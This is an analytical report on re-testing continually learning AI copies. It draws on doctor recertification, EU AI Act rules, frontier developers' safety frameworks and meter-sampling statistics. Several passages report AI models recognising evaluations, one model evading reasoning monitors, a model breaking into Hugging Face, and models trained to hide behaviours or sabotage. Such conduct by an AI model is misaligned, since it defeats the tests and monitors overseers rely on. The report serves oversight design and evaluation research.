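Revalidation followed two scandals, one over children's heart surgery in Bristol and the other over Harold Shipman, a general practitioner who murdered more than 200 of his patients. A knowledge test would hardly have stopped Shipman, so it made sense to look at what doctors do at work. But doctors collect much of the evidence themselves, and a dishonest one can leave things out.

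Archer, Cameron and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the regulatory impact of medical revalidation*, studied the system over three years for the GMC. They analysed records on nearly 281,000 doctors, ran surveys with more than 85,000 participants and recorded 44 appraisals. Appraisers identified some problems, particularly with health and workplaces, and often resolved them. But the team found no statistical evidence that employers were referring fewer doctors to the GMC because they had caught problems earlier. Many doctors also doubted that appraisal would expose bad colleagues.

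Revalidation could still protect patients if it led weaker doctors to retire. Gutacker, Bloor and colleagues (2019), in *Does regulation increase the rate at which doctors leave practice?*, followed 19,334 senior hospital doctors in England. After the policy began, doctors awaiting revalidation left practice at 2.3 times the earlier rate. But the doctors who left had not had significantly higher patient death rates than those who stayed, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. Revalidation seems to have led experienced doctors to leave without selecting the worse ones, at least as measured by death rates.

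### How doctors change over a career

The main reason to recheck doctors is that they may get worse. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 62 evaluations that related knowledge or quality of care to a doctor's age or years in practice. In 32 of them, more experienced doctors did worse on every measure, and in another 13 they did worse on some. They did better in only two.

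| What the studies measured | Evaluations | Worse with experience on some or all measures |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 12 | 12 |
| Diagnosis, screening and prevention | 24 | 15 |
| Treatment | 19 | 14 |
| Patients' health | 7 | 4 |

The evidence that doctors decline with experience is strongest for their knowledge and weaker for their patients' health. In one of the better studies of patients, which covered 39,007 people admitted with heart attacks, mortality was 0.5% higher for each year since the treating doctor had graduated, after adjustment for how ill the patients were and where they were treated. Three of the seven studies of patients' health found no link with experience.

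These studies compare older doctors with younger ones, rather than following the same doctors as they age. Choudhry and colleagues note that the difference may therefore be generational. Doctors who trained before medicine adopted evidence-based guidelines may follow them less, and today's young doctors may not decline in the same way. The review also suggests that doctors learn a set of methods in training and do not regularly update them. If so, part of the decline comes from medicine changing while the doctor's methods stay the same, as happens with a locked medical device. A copy of an AI that keeps learning could instead become less safe because its behavior changes while the safety standard stays the same.

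But experience helps at the start. Fierce Healthcare's *Mortality higher for patients treated by inexperienced hospitalists, study finds* reports that among patients of doctors who work only in hospitals, 10.5% died within 30 days when the doctor was in the first year of practice, compared with 9.97% in the second. The rate changed little after that.

### Scores that predict outcomes

Doctors' examination scores help predict how their patients fare. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covered 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors and 455,120 hospital stays. Patients whose doctor had scored in the top quarter on ABIM's first certification examination were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. About 3.5% of all patients died within that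 time, so the difference is roughly three deaths per thousand admissions. By 30 days, the relative difference had shrunk to 3.5%.

The same study compared the examination with supervisors' ratings of the doctors at the end of training. These ratings predicted neither deaths nor readmissions. This is some evidence against relying on workplace judgement, as the GMC does, though supervisors may notice failings that don't show up in a death rate.

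A similar result comes from the examination that doctors take to get a licence. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, analysed 150,907 patients of 1,744 doctors in Pennsylvania. Each additional standard deviation in a doctor's score was associated with 6% lower odds of a patient dying in hospital. But board certification made no significant difference once the model included those scores. Differences between doctors accounted for only about 5% of the variation in mortality, compared with 12% for those between hospitals.

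Both studies concern examinations at the start of a career. For recertification, ABIM cites a 2021 study of visits for problems that doctors often misdiagnose. Patients whose doctors did well on the diagnostic questions in their recertification examination had a 35% lower risk of death and a 31% lower risk of going into hospital. Several of the researchers work for the organisations that run these examinations, and one author of the 2024 study is ABIM's president, so they have an interest in the answer, although the samples are large and the results agree.

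### Whether requiring the examination helps

An examination score can predict patient outcomes even if the examination doesn't improve them. Able, careful doctors probably score well and treat patients well, and would still treat them well if nobody retested them. To measure the effect of requiring recertification, researchers need to compare doctors who had to recertify with similar doctors who did not.

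Gray and colleagues' *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014) used ABIM's 1990 cut-off to compare two groups of internists. The 956 who had certified in 1991 had to meet the new requirement in 2001, while the 974 who had certified in 1989 were exempt. The researchers counted hospital stays that good outpatient care might have prevented among about 154,000 patients whom these doctors had treated in 2001, and compared the years before 2001 with the years after.

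Such stays rose from 37.9 to 61.8 per 1,000 patients a year in the first group and from 37.0 to 61.4 in the second, presumably because the patients were getting older. In the statistical analysis, the two increases differed by 0.1 stays per 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 fewer to 1.9 more. This is consistent with a benefit of about 3% at most. Annual costs grew by $167 less per patient in the group that had to recertify, about 2.5% of the average cost. That saving counts in the requirement's favour, but it is not evidence of better health.

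A smaller study in the same issue of the journal *JAMA* also found no benefit. Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, in *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification* (2014), compared 71 internists with time-limited certificates to 34 with lifelong ones, all at four hospitals for military veterans. The groups did not differ significantly on any of ten measures, such as control of blood pressure and use of aspirin after a heart attack. But with only 105 doctors, many of the estimates were imprecise. The result for aspirin is compatible with odds of correct treatment anywhere from 42% lower to 68% higher. The lifelong certificates were also all older, so the effect of the certificate is hard to separate from that of the doctor's age.

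Later evidence is more favorable to recertification but comes from a weaker study design. *Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status* (2018) covers 1,260 internists who first certified in 1991, and compares those who had kept up their certification 20 years later with those who had let it lapse. Those who had kept it up did slightly better in five categories of care, according to I.M. Matters' *ABIM study finds MOC status associated with higher HEDIS process measures* (2018). But the doctors chose whether to keep up their certification, and more conscientious doctors may have been more likely to do so.

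The two kinds of evidence are compatible, given how the requirement could help. It could remove weak doctors, but it removes very few. Suppose the doctors who failed to meet the requirement in 2025, who held 1% of certificates, had patients who died 8% more often than average, and all those doctors stopped work. The average death rate would fall by less than 0.1%. In practice many would keep working, since losing certification does not take away a doctor's licence. The requirement could also make doctors study, but any benefit from that was too small or too short-lived for the 2014 studies to detect.

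Recertification of doctors is weak partly because its results have few consequences. A developer could do much more with a test that predicts well, because it can withdraw a copy after one bad result.

### The objections and the boards' replies

Doctors have complained about the programme almost since it began. In 2014 ABIM added requirements that doctors had to meet every two years, on top of the ten-year examination, and internists responded with what *Board Certification* (Gilman, Miller and Goldstein, 2017) calls "open revolt". ABIM now charges $220 a year for a doctor's first certificate and another $700 for the ten-year examination, but most of the cost is the value of the doctor's own time.

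Physicians complain equally often that the material is irrelevant to their work. An internist who sees only diabetic patients, for example, has to revise the whole specialty. *A Narrative Review of the Development and Outcomes* (American Board of Medical Specialties, 2024) cites a 2016 survey sent to more than 4,500 physicians, in which only 24% of respondents thought the programme's activities were relevant to their patients and 14% thought them worth the time and effort. The American Medical Association has called for the boards to drop examinations and let doctors choose their own courses. *Maintenance of Certification* (2013), a critic's essay, argues that only individual physicians can judge what they need to learn.

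The boards' best reply is that people are poor judges of what they don't know. The American Board of Medical Specialties cites research in which doctors' self-ratings agreed poorly with outside assessments, and even the weakest performers thought they were above average. A doctor who has never heard of a new treatment will not sign up for a course on it. In a 2018 survey of the public, 95% said that physicians should have to show that they are up to date. This reply makes a good case for some outside check, but it doesn't show that the existing one improves care.

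The boards have also changed how they assess physicians. In 2014 the anaesthesiologists' board began trying shorter online tests, and within about seven years every board offered an alternative to the single long examination. ABIM dropped its two-year points rule in January 2025. Its president told Healio, in *‘We’re listening’: ABIM axes ‘confusing’ MOC program requirement* (2025), that the rule had caused confusion and added no value. Some specialists can now choose quarterly questions weighted towards the work they do.

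Doctors probably learn more from frequent questions with feedback than from one examination a decade. In a survey that ABIM cites, 95% of doctors said they had learned from the quarterly questions, and 73% said they had changed, or meant to change, how they treated patients. These results are self-reported, and the boards themselves describe doctors as poor judges of their own skill. The evidence that scores predict patients' outcomes comes from long examinations, so researchers would have to show that scores on short, open-book ones also predict them.

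### Knowledge, conduct and preparation

An examination tests reasonably well whether a doctor knows the right dose. It is a poor test of whether the doctor will stay late to check on a patient, admit a mistake or refuse a drug company's money, because a doctor who does none of these things can still give the right answer.

Physicians' knowledge and conduct are somewhat related. Internists who passed a recertification examination within ten years of first certifying were less than half as likely to face discipline from a state medical board as those who did not, according to ABIM (2018). Perhaps the same conscientiousness leads a person to study and to behave well. The connection may not hold for an AI, since several of the learning agents in the experiments above became better at their work and less safe at the same time.

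A known date also gives doctors time to prepare. A doctor with an examination in October will spend September revising, so the score overstates what he or she knew in June. This does little harm when the examination tests knowledge, because the revision is useful in itself, but a doctor who behaves well only while someone is watching has learned nothing of use to patients.

An AI copy could come to prepare for its re-assessments without any intention to deceive. Suppose a developer re-assesses every copy on the first Monday of each quarter and retires those that fail. Copies that happen to have learned caution towards test-like requests will survive more often, whatever they do during the rest of the quarter. Testing a duplicate and then deleting it keeps the copy from learning the questions, but the re-assessments will still favour copies that are cautious with test-like requests.

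### Tests that a model can recognise

AI evaluators hope that a model, unlike a doctor taking an exam, doesn't know it is being tested, but this hope has become harder to sustain. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, not far below the human score of 0.92.

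Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent being in a test, and the model then misbehaved more in some cases. OpenAI reported more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew when it was being evaluated in the model's system card, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). According to the card, the model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so evaluators can't rely on that reasoning to reveal that it has recognised a test.

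A developer can learn much less from a scheduled re-assessment if bad copies recognise it, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that 5% of copies have learned to misbehave in ordinary work, that a test catches 90% of them when they don't recognise it, and that it never fails a good copy. A copy that passes then has about a 0.5% chance of being bad, down from 5%. Now suppose that bad copies recognise the test four times out of five and behave well when they do. The test then catches only 18% of them, and a copy that passes still has about a 4% chance of being bad.

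Repeating the test on hundreds of copies may not help either. This is a good way to find a rare fault only if each trial gives the fault an independent chance to appear. If some feature of the test reveals that it is a test, every copy may detect that feature, and 600 clean results could be little better evidence than one.

Learning on the job may make tests even easier to recognize. Before release, a model has no job to compare a test with. But a copy that has spent six months at a law firm knows how the partners write, who the clients are and what a normal week looks like, so a standard test question about an unknown client would stand out.

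The developer's best response is to make the test resemble the copy's ordinary work, much like the GMC's reliance on workplace evidence but with better records. It could replay a real week of the law firm's requests to an isolated duplicate, with one document changed so that an honest answer would be inconvenient. To recognise the test, the duplicate would have to spot one altered file among hundreds of genuine ones. This works for faults that ordinary work can reveal. It is much harder to test for the most serious faults this way, such as a willingness to use a stolen password to escape the developer's control. Nothing in a normal week at a law firm resembles that opportunity, so a copy has good reason to suspect a test when one appears.

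## AI law and company rules for re-testing changed models

Medical boards and aviation authorities mostly recheck people at set intervals, but AI rules more often require new tests only after a change that is large enough or of a certain kind. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has some of the most detailed rules of this kind, and it explicitly covers systems that keep learning.

### The EU's exemption for planned learning

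The Act is strictest about high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control the safety of a regulated product. Before selling one, the provider (usually the developer) must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. If the system later undergoes a "substantial modification", the law treats it as a new system that needs a new assessment.

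*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a policy paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), explains how Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification. It is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's assessed purpose. In one of the paper's examples, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer then uses it to pick staff for promotion, feeding it attendance records and adding video analysis, that is probably a substantial modification. If the retailer only retrains the tool on the past year's applications, the answer is less clear, because even routine retraining can change how well the tool works for different demographic groups.

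Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, says that changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if they were "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and appear in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the provider must also have assessed those changes at that time. This exemption works much like a predetermined change control plan for a medical device.

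Two other duties continue after the sale. Under Article 15, the provider of a learning system must reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data the system later learns from. Suppose a hiring tool ranks applicants from one college too low. The employer then rarely hires them, so the tool gets little data that could correct its ranking. Under Article 72, the provider must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check that it still complies.

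None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the Act, states that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities have made compliance harder than expected. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. The Act doesn't specify whether learning during use counts as a design change.

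### One hiring tool at a hundred employers

Suppose a company sells a hiring tool to a hundred employers, and each employer's copy learns from its own recruiters' decisions. The company described this learning in its conformity assessment and required each copy to shortlist women at no less than 90% of the rate for equally qualified men. A year later, three of the hundred copies don't meet that requirement.

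The 97 are probably exempt. This is not certain because Article 43(4) refers to changes that the provider has pre-determined, and the provider set only the limits, not what each copy would learn. CERRE reads the exemption as covering learning that stays within the limits of the original risk assessment. That seems sensible, since a stricter reading would exempt almost nothing.

The other three copies have probably undergone a substantial modification, but it is unclear what the provider must assess again. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment even if the modified system stays with its current user, which suggests that one employer's copy can become a new system on its own. The provider would then have to carry out three assessments, one for each employer's copy. But the provider sold one product with one learning procedure, and that procedure allowed three copies to cross the limit, so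 a regulator could reasonably conclude that the assessment of all hundred copies was wrong.

It is also unclear who would have to do the new assessment. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. An employer whose hiring system learned from recruiters who kept rejecting women may have substantially modified it without knowing. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes a similar liability problem, in which a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination, a software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use then teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but did not intend it, and is probably the least able of the three to detect it.

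Providers have considerable influence over how often a changed tool needs a new assessment. CERRE points out that they can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, and a broader one leaves fewer later changes that count as unforeseen. The Act lets providers of hiring tools carry out the assessment without an outside body. A provider could therefore set generous limits on later changes, approve them itself and rarely have to assess the tool again. Authorities can challenge the assessment later, but they would first need a reason to examine it.

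Monitoring could miss the problem too. If half the copies came to favour men and the other half women by the same amount, the provider's combined figures would show no bias. The Act requires the provider to monitor the system, but it doesn't specify whether the provider must report results for each copy.

Some harm may also come from how systems interact. In CERRE's hospital example, one company updates a tool that scores surgical patients' risk, as the tool's approved plan allows. Another company's ward alarm uses those scores to decide how readily to alert staff, so the alarm may work less well after the update even though nobody has changed it. A copy that keeps learning could likewise affect any system that relies on its output, even while staying within its own limits.

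CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether many small updates, each too minor to count on its own, add up to a substantial modification. This would address the medical-device problem of small losses that add up. CERRE also recommends exempting routine updates from the rules, so that companies are not discouraged from improving their products. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from this exemption, were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the paper's series, though CERRE says its research is independent.

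### General-purpose models

The law firm's copy from the opening example would probably not be a high-risk system at first. It would run on a general-purpose model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, and would have no conformity assessment to compare later changes with. It could still move into high-risk work. If the partners let it organise their recruitment files and it learned that they liked a ranked list of candidates, it might start screening job applicants without anyone deciding that it should. CERRE notes that the Act is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

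Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for large-scale harm). The guidelines' indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

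A single copy would practically never reach that level by learning at work. Suppose the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations and the model uses 100 billion weights for each token. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a copy would have to learn from about 17 trillion tokens to use a third as much computing power. At a million tokens a day, that would take over 45,000 years. A shared model that learned from billions of tokens every five hours, as Cursor's does, could reach that level in several years. But computing power is a poor measure of this risk, because researchers have made models misbehave broadly with very little extra training.

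When the original developer does the further training, the guidelines treat the result as the same model. A developer whose copies keep learning would therefore not have to register a new model, but its duty to assess the most powerful models would continue. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out how signatories can meet that duty, including when they must update the risk report they submit to regulators.

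| What triggers an update | Would learning in use trigger it? |
|---|---|
| A material change in the model's abilities or tendencies | Yes, if the developer notices the change |
| A material change in its use or in the systems that include it | Probably, if copies take up a new kind of work |
| A serious incident or near miss | Yes, but only after something has gone wrong |
| Six months since the last report, for a company's most capable models | Yes, because the exception for unchanged models would not apply |

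Learning in use could thus meet several of the code's triggers, but it is less clear when the new assessment would be due. If a developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the assessment before making the change available. For other changes, it has a reasonable time after finding out about the problem. A developer that switches on learning does so deliberately, but it doesn't choose any of the thousands of changes that follow. If each of those counted as deliberate, the developer would have to assess every one before making it available, which would make learning in use practically impossible. If none did, the copies could stay in use until someone noticed a material change.

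California's law on frontier AI leaves more to companies. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but large developers set out in their own frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require one.

### What makes companies test again

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the EU code, and each has its own safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the features such frameworks share. Some frameworks call for tests during training, before release and after release.

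Anthropic relies heavily on elapsed time. Since version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, it has aimed to publish a report on the risks from its models every three to six months. An earlier version required a full assessment after a large measured gain, or after six months' worth of further training and similar improvements. The second trigger would have suited copies that keep learning, because it counted gradual improvement even when no new model appeared. Anthropic also changes the policy often, listing three new versions between late April and early July 2026.

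OpenAI relies more on the stages of a model's development. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, requires evaluations before deployment and treats one-time tests of what a model can do as a lower bound, since better tools and prompting may later reveal more. The company also records foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk might no longer hold. An obvious one for a learning copy would be that it had learned something important, but the framework does not require OpenAI to include it. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company will reassess models at least every six months, and sooner if further training changes their abilities or new integrations raise the risk.

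OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, adds reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. These reviews come when a model is about to reach more people or gain more freedom. A released copy that learns for six months passes neither point, so these reviews alone would not catch its changes, though OpenAI does monitor models after release.

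OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, comes closer to covering a copy that learns. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. One could argue that a released model that kept learning from rewards would still be in its training run, so its developer would have to keep producing the documentation. However, OpenAI wrote the proposal for training inside the company and describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

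In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind plans to test its most powerful models regularly and to examine any that show an exceptional gain in ability. It sets alert thresholds below the level it considers dangerous, so that a model should trigger an alert before it can reach that level between two tests. This is a good idea for learning copies, though the margin needed depends on how fast abilities grow. Google can estimate that rate from its own training runs, but a copy's rate would depend on its job.

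A measured gain is the most relevant of these triggers, but it is also the hardest to use because a developer has to test a copy to detect the gain. A trigger based on elapsed time avoids this problem, but a company can meet a six-month deadline by testing only the model it released. None of the three companies' frameworks clearly requires testing the individual copies.

### How much a current assessment establishes

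Even a thorough assessment of a model that stays fixed leaves a lot of doubt. Anthropic concluded in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

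The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but made no redactions.

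If a model is considered low-risk mainly because it lacks certain abilities, that assurance weakens as its copies learn, because learning is meant to add abilities.

Anthropic's argument also depends on how it trained the models. The report claims that the particular training processes were somewhat unlikely to have produced hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. If a copy learned from six months of legal work at a law firm, that work would be part of its training process, and Anthropic would have no review of it to cite.

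The assessments also apply only to certain models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the claims in Anthropic's February report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the August report covered models as of 15 July, before the release of Claude Opus 5. A copy that learned enough to outperform every model in a report would arguably fall outside that report, even if it started as one of those models.

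METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI could speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. If a developer and a well-informed reviewer can disagree about whether a fixed model has crossed a threshold, the developer could easily fail to notice when one learning copy in a thousand crosses it.

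### Proposed reforms and their costs

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, argues that models that keep learning while in use would weaken two popular approaches to regulation. Some laws cover models based on the computing power used to train them, which becomes a less reliable guide to ability if models improve afterwards. Other proposals regulate the developer's conduct, but the developer loses some control once users' work can change the model. He expects regulators to face pressure either to examine individual copies or to restrict how developers let models change.

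The second option seems more practical where one developer serves many customers, since a regulator could examine one learning procedure instead of a thousand copies. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that governments should decide which systems are too risky to build at all, partly because agents that learn in use may change until their safety tests no longer apply. This would avoid re-testing the most dangerous systems, but regulators would have to predict what a system could become, and a ban broad enough to be safe would also rule out many harmless systems that learn.

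The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's January 2026 article, which introduced CodeBot, proposes more specific reforms. One is to automatically re-evaluate copies that drift too far, which requires deciding what to measure. The distance between the old and new weights is easy to calculate, but tiny weight changes have caused emergent misalignment, and a large change might only mean that the copy has learned a lot of new case law. A developer could instead compare the copy's answers with the checkpoint's on a fixed set of questions. This comes closer to measuring the behavior that matters, but it would miss changes that the questions don't cover.

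Another proposal is to keep detailed logs of what each copy learned. After an accident, investigators could use them to work out whether the fault came from the original training or from later experience, and then search for other copies with similar experience. But useful logs would contain clients' secrets at a law firm and patients' records at a hospital. Leaving out these details would protect privacy but would also remove the evidence investigators most need.

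The Initiative also suggests separating the parts of a model that learn from the parts that keep it safe. This would make re-testing easier if the safety parts stayed fixed and kept control of the model's behavior. Nobody yet knows how to build a capable model this way, and it might not be enough, since agents that learned only through notes became less safe without any change to their weights.

Evaluators could also give each result an expiry date, which the Initiative calls a validity horizon. This is the cheapest of the proposals, and it would at least stop customers from relying on a two-year-old report. But a short period would make re-testing expensive, and a long one could leave an unsafe copy in use for months. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent went from safe to unsafe within ten rounds, so an expiry date based on average drift would have come too late.

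The most demanding proposal is continuous certification, under which regulators would watch a model's behaviour in real time. OpenAI's new monitoring gives some idea of the computing power this would take. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that it samples every token, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to the computing power needed, so monitoring a thousand copies would take as much as running 200 more. Monitoring also helps only if the company turns it on. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

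Regulators would also need staff who could interpret the alerts. They would be able to see much of what people ask an AI in private, and Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous monitoring of individual copies could raise serious privacy concerns. A developer could reduce these concerns by running the monitors itself and passing on only alerts and summary figures, but the regulator would then depend on the developer to decide what counted as an alert.

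The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, could reduce the work of frequent checks. If researchers knew of 50 internal features that produced refusals, a developer could check them after every batch of learning without running thousands of test prompts. These checks might detect damage before the copy's behaviour changed. However, current methods mostly describe a model at one moment, and learning could leave all 50 features intact while giving the copy a new way to bypass them.

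## Testing a sample of the copies

A developer that can't test every copy could test a sample and draw conclusions about the rest, as utilities do with their meters. A gas supplier installs thousands of meters from one batch, all accurate at first. Over the years, dust, temperature changes and knocks affect each meter differently, so some households pay for gas they did not use.

### How inspectors sample utility meters

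Regulators usually let a meter stay in use for a fixed number of years, after which the supplier has to retest or replace it. Replacing a whole batch is wasteful if nearly all of its meters are still accurate. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) therefore publishes a procedure for extending the period, meant for countries without rules of their own. OIML's *Surveillance of utility meters in service on the basis of sampling inspections* (2017) works like this:

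1. The supplier groups meters into a lot. They must have the same manufacturer, type, accuracy class and approval number, and nearly the same age. Water meters belong in one lot only if the water that ran through them was of similar quality.
2. The inspecting body draws a random sample, or supervises the draw, so that every meter in the lot has the same chance of selection.
3. It tests those meters as they are, without repair or adjustment, by the methods used when they were new.
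4. It counts the failures and looks up the limit for a lot of that size.
5. If the lot passes, all its meters stay in use for a further period, normally half as long as the first. If it fails, the supplier must take every meter in the lot out of service, including the accurate ones.

| Meters in the lot | Meters tested | Most failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,200 | 50 | 1 |
| 1,201 to 3,200 | 80 | 3 |
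| 3,201 to 10,000 | 125 | 5 |
| 10,001 to 35,000 | 200 | 10 |

Under this plan, a lot with 8% faulty meters has at most a 10% chance of passing. A sample of 200 is enough for 35,000 meters because its precision depends mainly on the sample's size and very little on the total number of meters.

The procedure also limits cheating. The supplier can't switch to another sampling plan once sampling has begun, and it may use spares to replace damaged or missing meters only up to about 6% of the sample. If more are unusable, the application fails. An AI developer would need a similar rule for copies that had crashed or whose customers refused a test, since those might well be the worst ones.

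The plan in the first row of the table would apply to a thousand copies of an AI, but it is far too lenient for most safety purposes. If ten of the thousand were bad, a sample of 50 would contain none of them about 60% of the time. Because the plan also allows one failure, the copies would pass 91% of the time.

### Finding a bad copy among a thousand

Suppose the developer wants to find at least one of the ten bad copies and picks copies at random. The first copy is good with probability 990/1000. If it is good, the second is good with probability 989/999, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance of missing every bad copy:

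P(miss all) = C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

Here N is the number of copies, K is the number of bad ones, n is the number tested, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A good approximation of the chance of missing every bad copy is (1 − n/N)^K, because each bad copy has a 1 − n/N chance of being left out. With ten bad copies, the developer must test at least 258 copies to bring the chance of missing them all below 5%.

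A real test may also fail to detect a bad copy. If it detects bad copies half the time, each one has only a 12.9% chance of being both picked and detected. The chance that all ten go undetected is then about 0.871^10, or 25%, so the 258 tests find at least one bad copy about 75% of the time.

| Bad copies in 1,000 | Tests for a 95% chance of finding one, perfect test | The same, if the test catches half |
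|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | Impossible with one test per copy |
| 5 | 450 | About 900 |
| 10 | 258 | About 520 |
| 50 | 57 | About 115 |
| 100 | 29 | About 60 |

When a test is unreliable, testing more copies is better than repeating the test on the same ones. Testing 258 copies twice each would find a bad one about 88% of the time, compared with 95% for testing 516 copies once each.

These figures assume that the test has an independent chance of catching each bad copy, but research on auditing suggests otherwise. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each hide one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses at what it was hiding. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, so a detection rate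 of one half is realistic for a well-hidden fault.

But the rate varied widely between behaviours. Using conversation alone, the agent found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. With one set of models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, it succeeded in 1 of 16. If ten copies learned the same fault from similar work, a test might catch nearly all of them or nearly none. If those two possibilities are equally likely, the 258 tests would find at least one faulty copy about 47% of the time, and testing all thousand copies would raise that to 50%.

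Faults that a model doesn't hide are easier to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic openly. The pair did not flag either of two harmless models, which is encouraging, but two models are too few to give a good estimate of how often false alarms would occur among hundreds of copies.

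A large sample gives false alarms many chances to occur. If the test wrongly fails 1% of good copies, a sample of 258 good copies has a 93% chance of at least one failure, so a developer that stopped every copy after a single failure would usually stop a good fleet. Relying on a repeat test is also risky, because a bad copy that the test catches half the time would pass the repeat half the time. Canada's rules for meters, issued by the federal industry department (ISED, 2023), offer a better approach. The owner must keep a defective meter for review, investigate the cause and report on it before anyone decides whether the lot is acceptable.

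### Sampling by job

So far the thousand copies have counted as one lot. They would meet most of OIML's conditions, since they have the same maker, type and age. They would fail the equivalent of the condition about water quality, which exists because different water may wear meters differently. ISED also requires meters in a lot to have the same firmware, the software built into the device, unless the owner can document that the versions are similar enough. Copies whose weights change separately are arguably running different firmware from one another starting on their first day at work.

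Suppose the copies do 20 jobs, with 50 copies in each. A random sample of 20 copies has a 35% chance of missing any given job, and on average it misses seven of the 20 jobs. Picking one copy at random from each job also takes 20 tests and misses none. This is stratified sampling, which means dividing a population into groups that are likely to differ and sampling from every group.

Testing one copy per job helps more when the copies within a job are similar. If all 50 copies in one job have learned to conceal billing errors, a perfect test of one copy per job is certain to reveal it, compared with a 65% chance for the random sample. If only ten of those 50 have learned to do so, the stratified sample has a 20% chance of including one of them, barely more than the random sample's 18%.

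Similarity within a job also makes it wasteful to test many copies from a few jobs. If the developer tests m copies in each of several randomly chosen jobs, for a total of n, the results contain roughly as much information about the whole fleet as this many copies drawn independently:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The correlation ρ measures how alike copies in the same job are, from 0 if they are no more alike than copies in different jobs to 1 if they always pass or fail together. If ρ is 0.5, testing all 50 copies in each of five jobs takes 250 tests but gives only about as much information as testing ten independent copies. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for copies that keep learning. A developer could begin to estimate it by testing two copies from each job instead of one.

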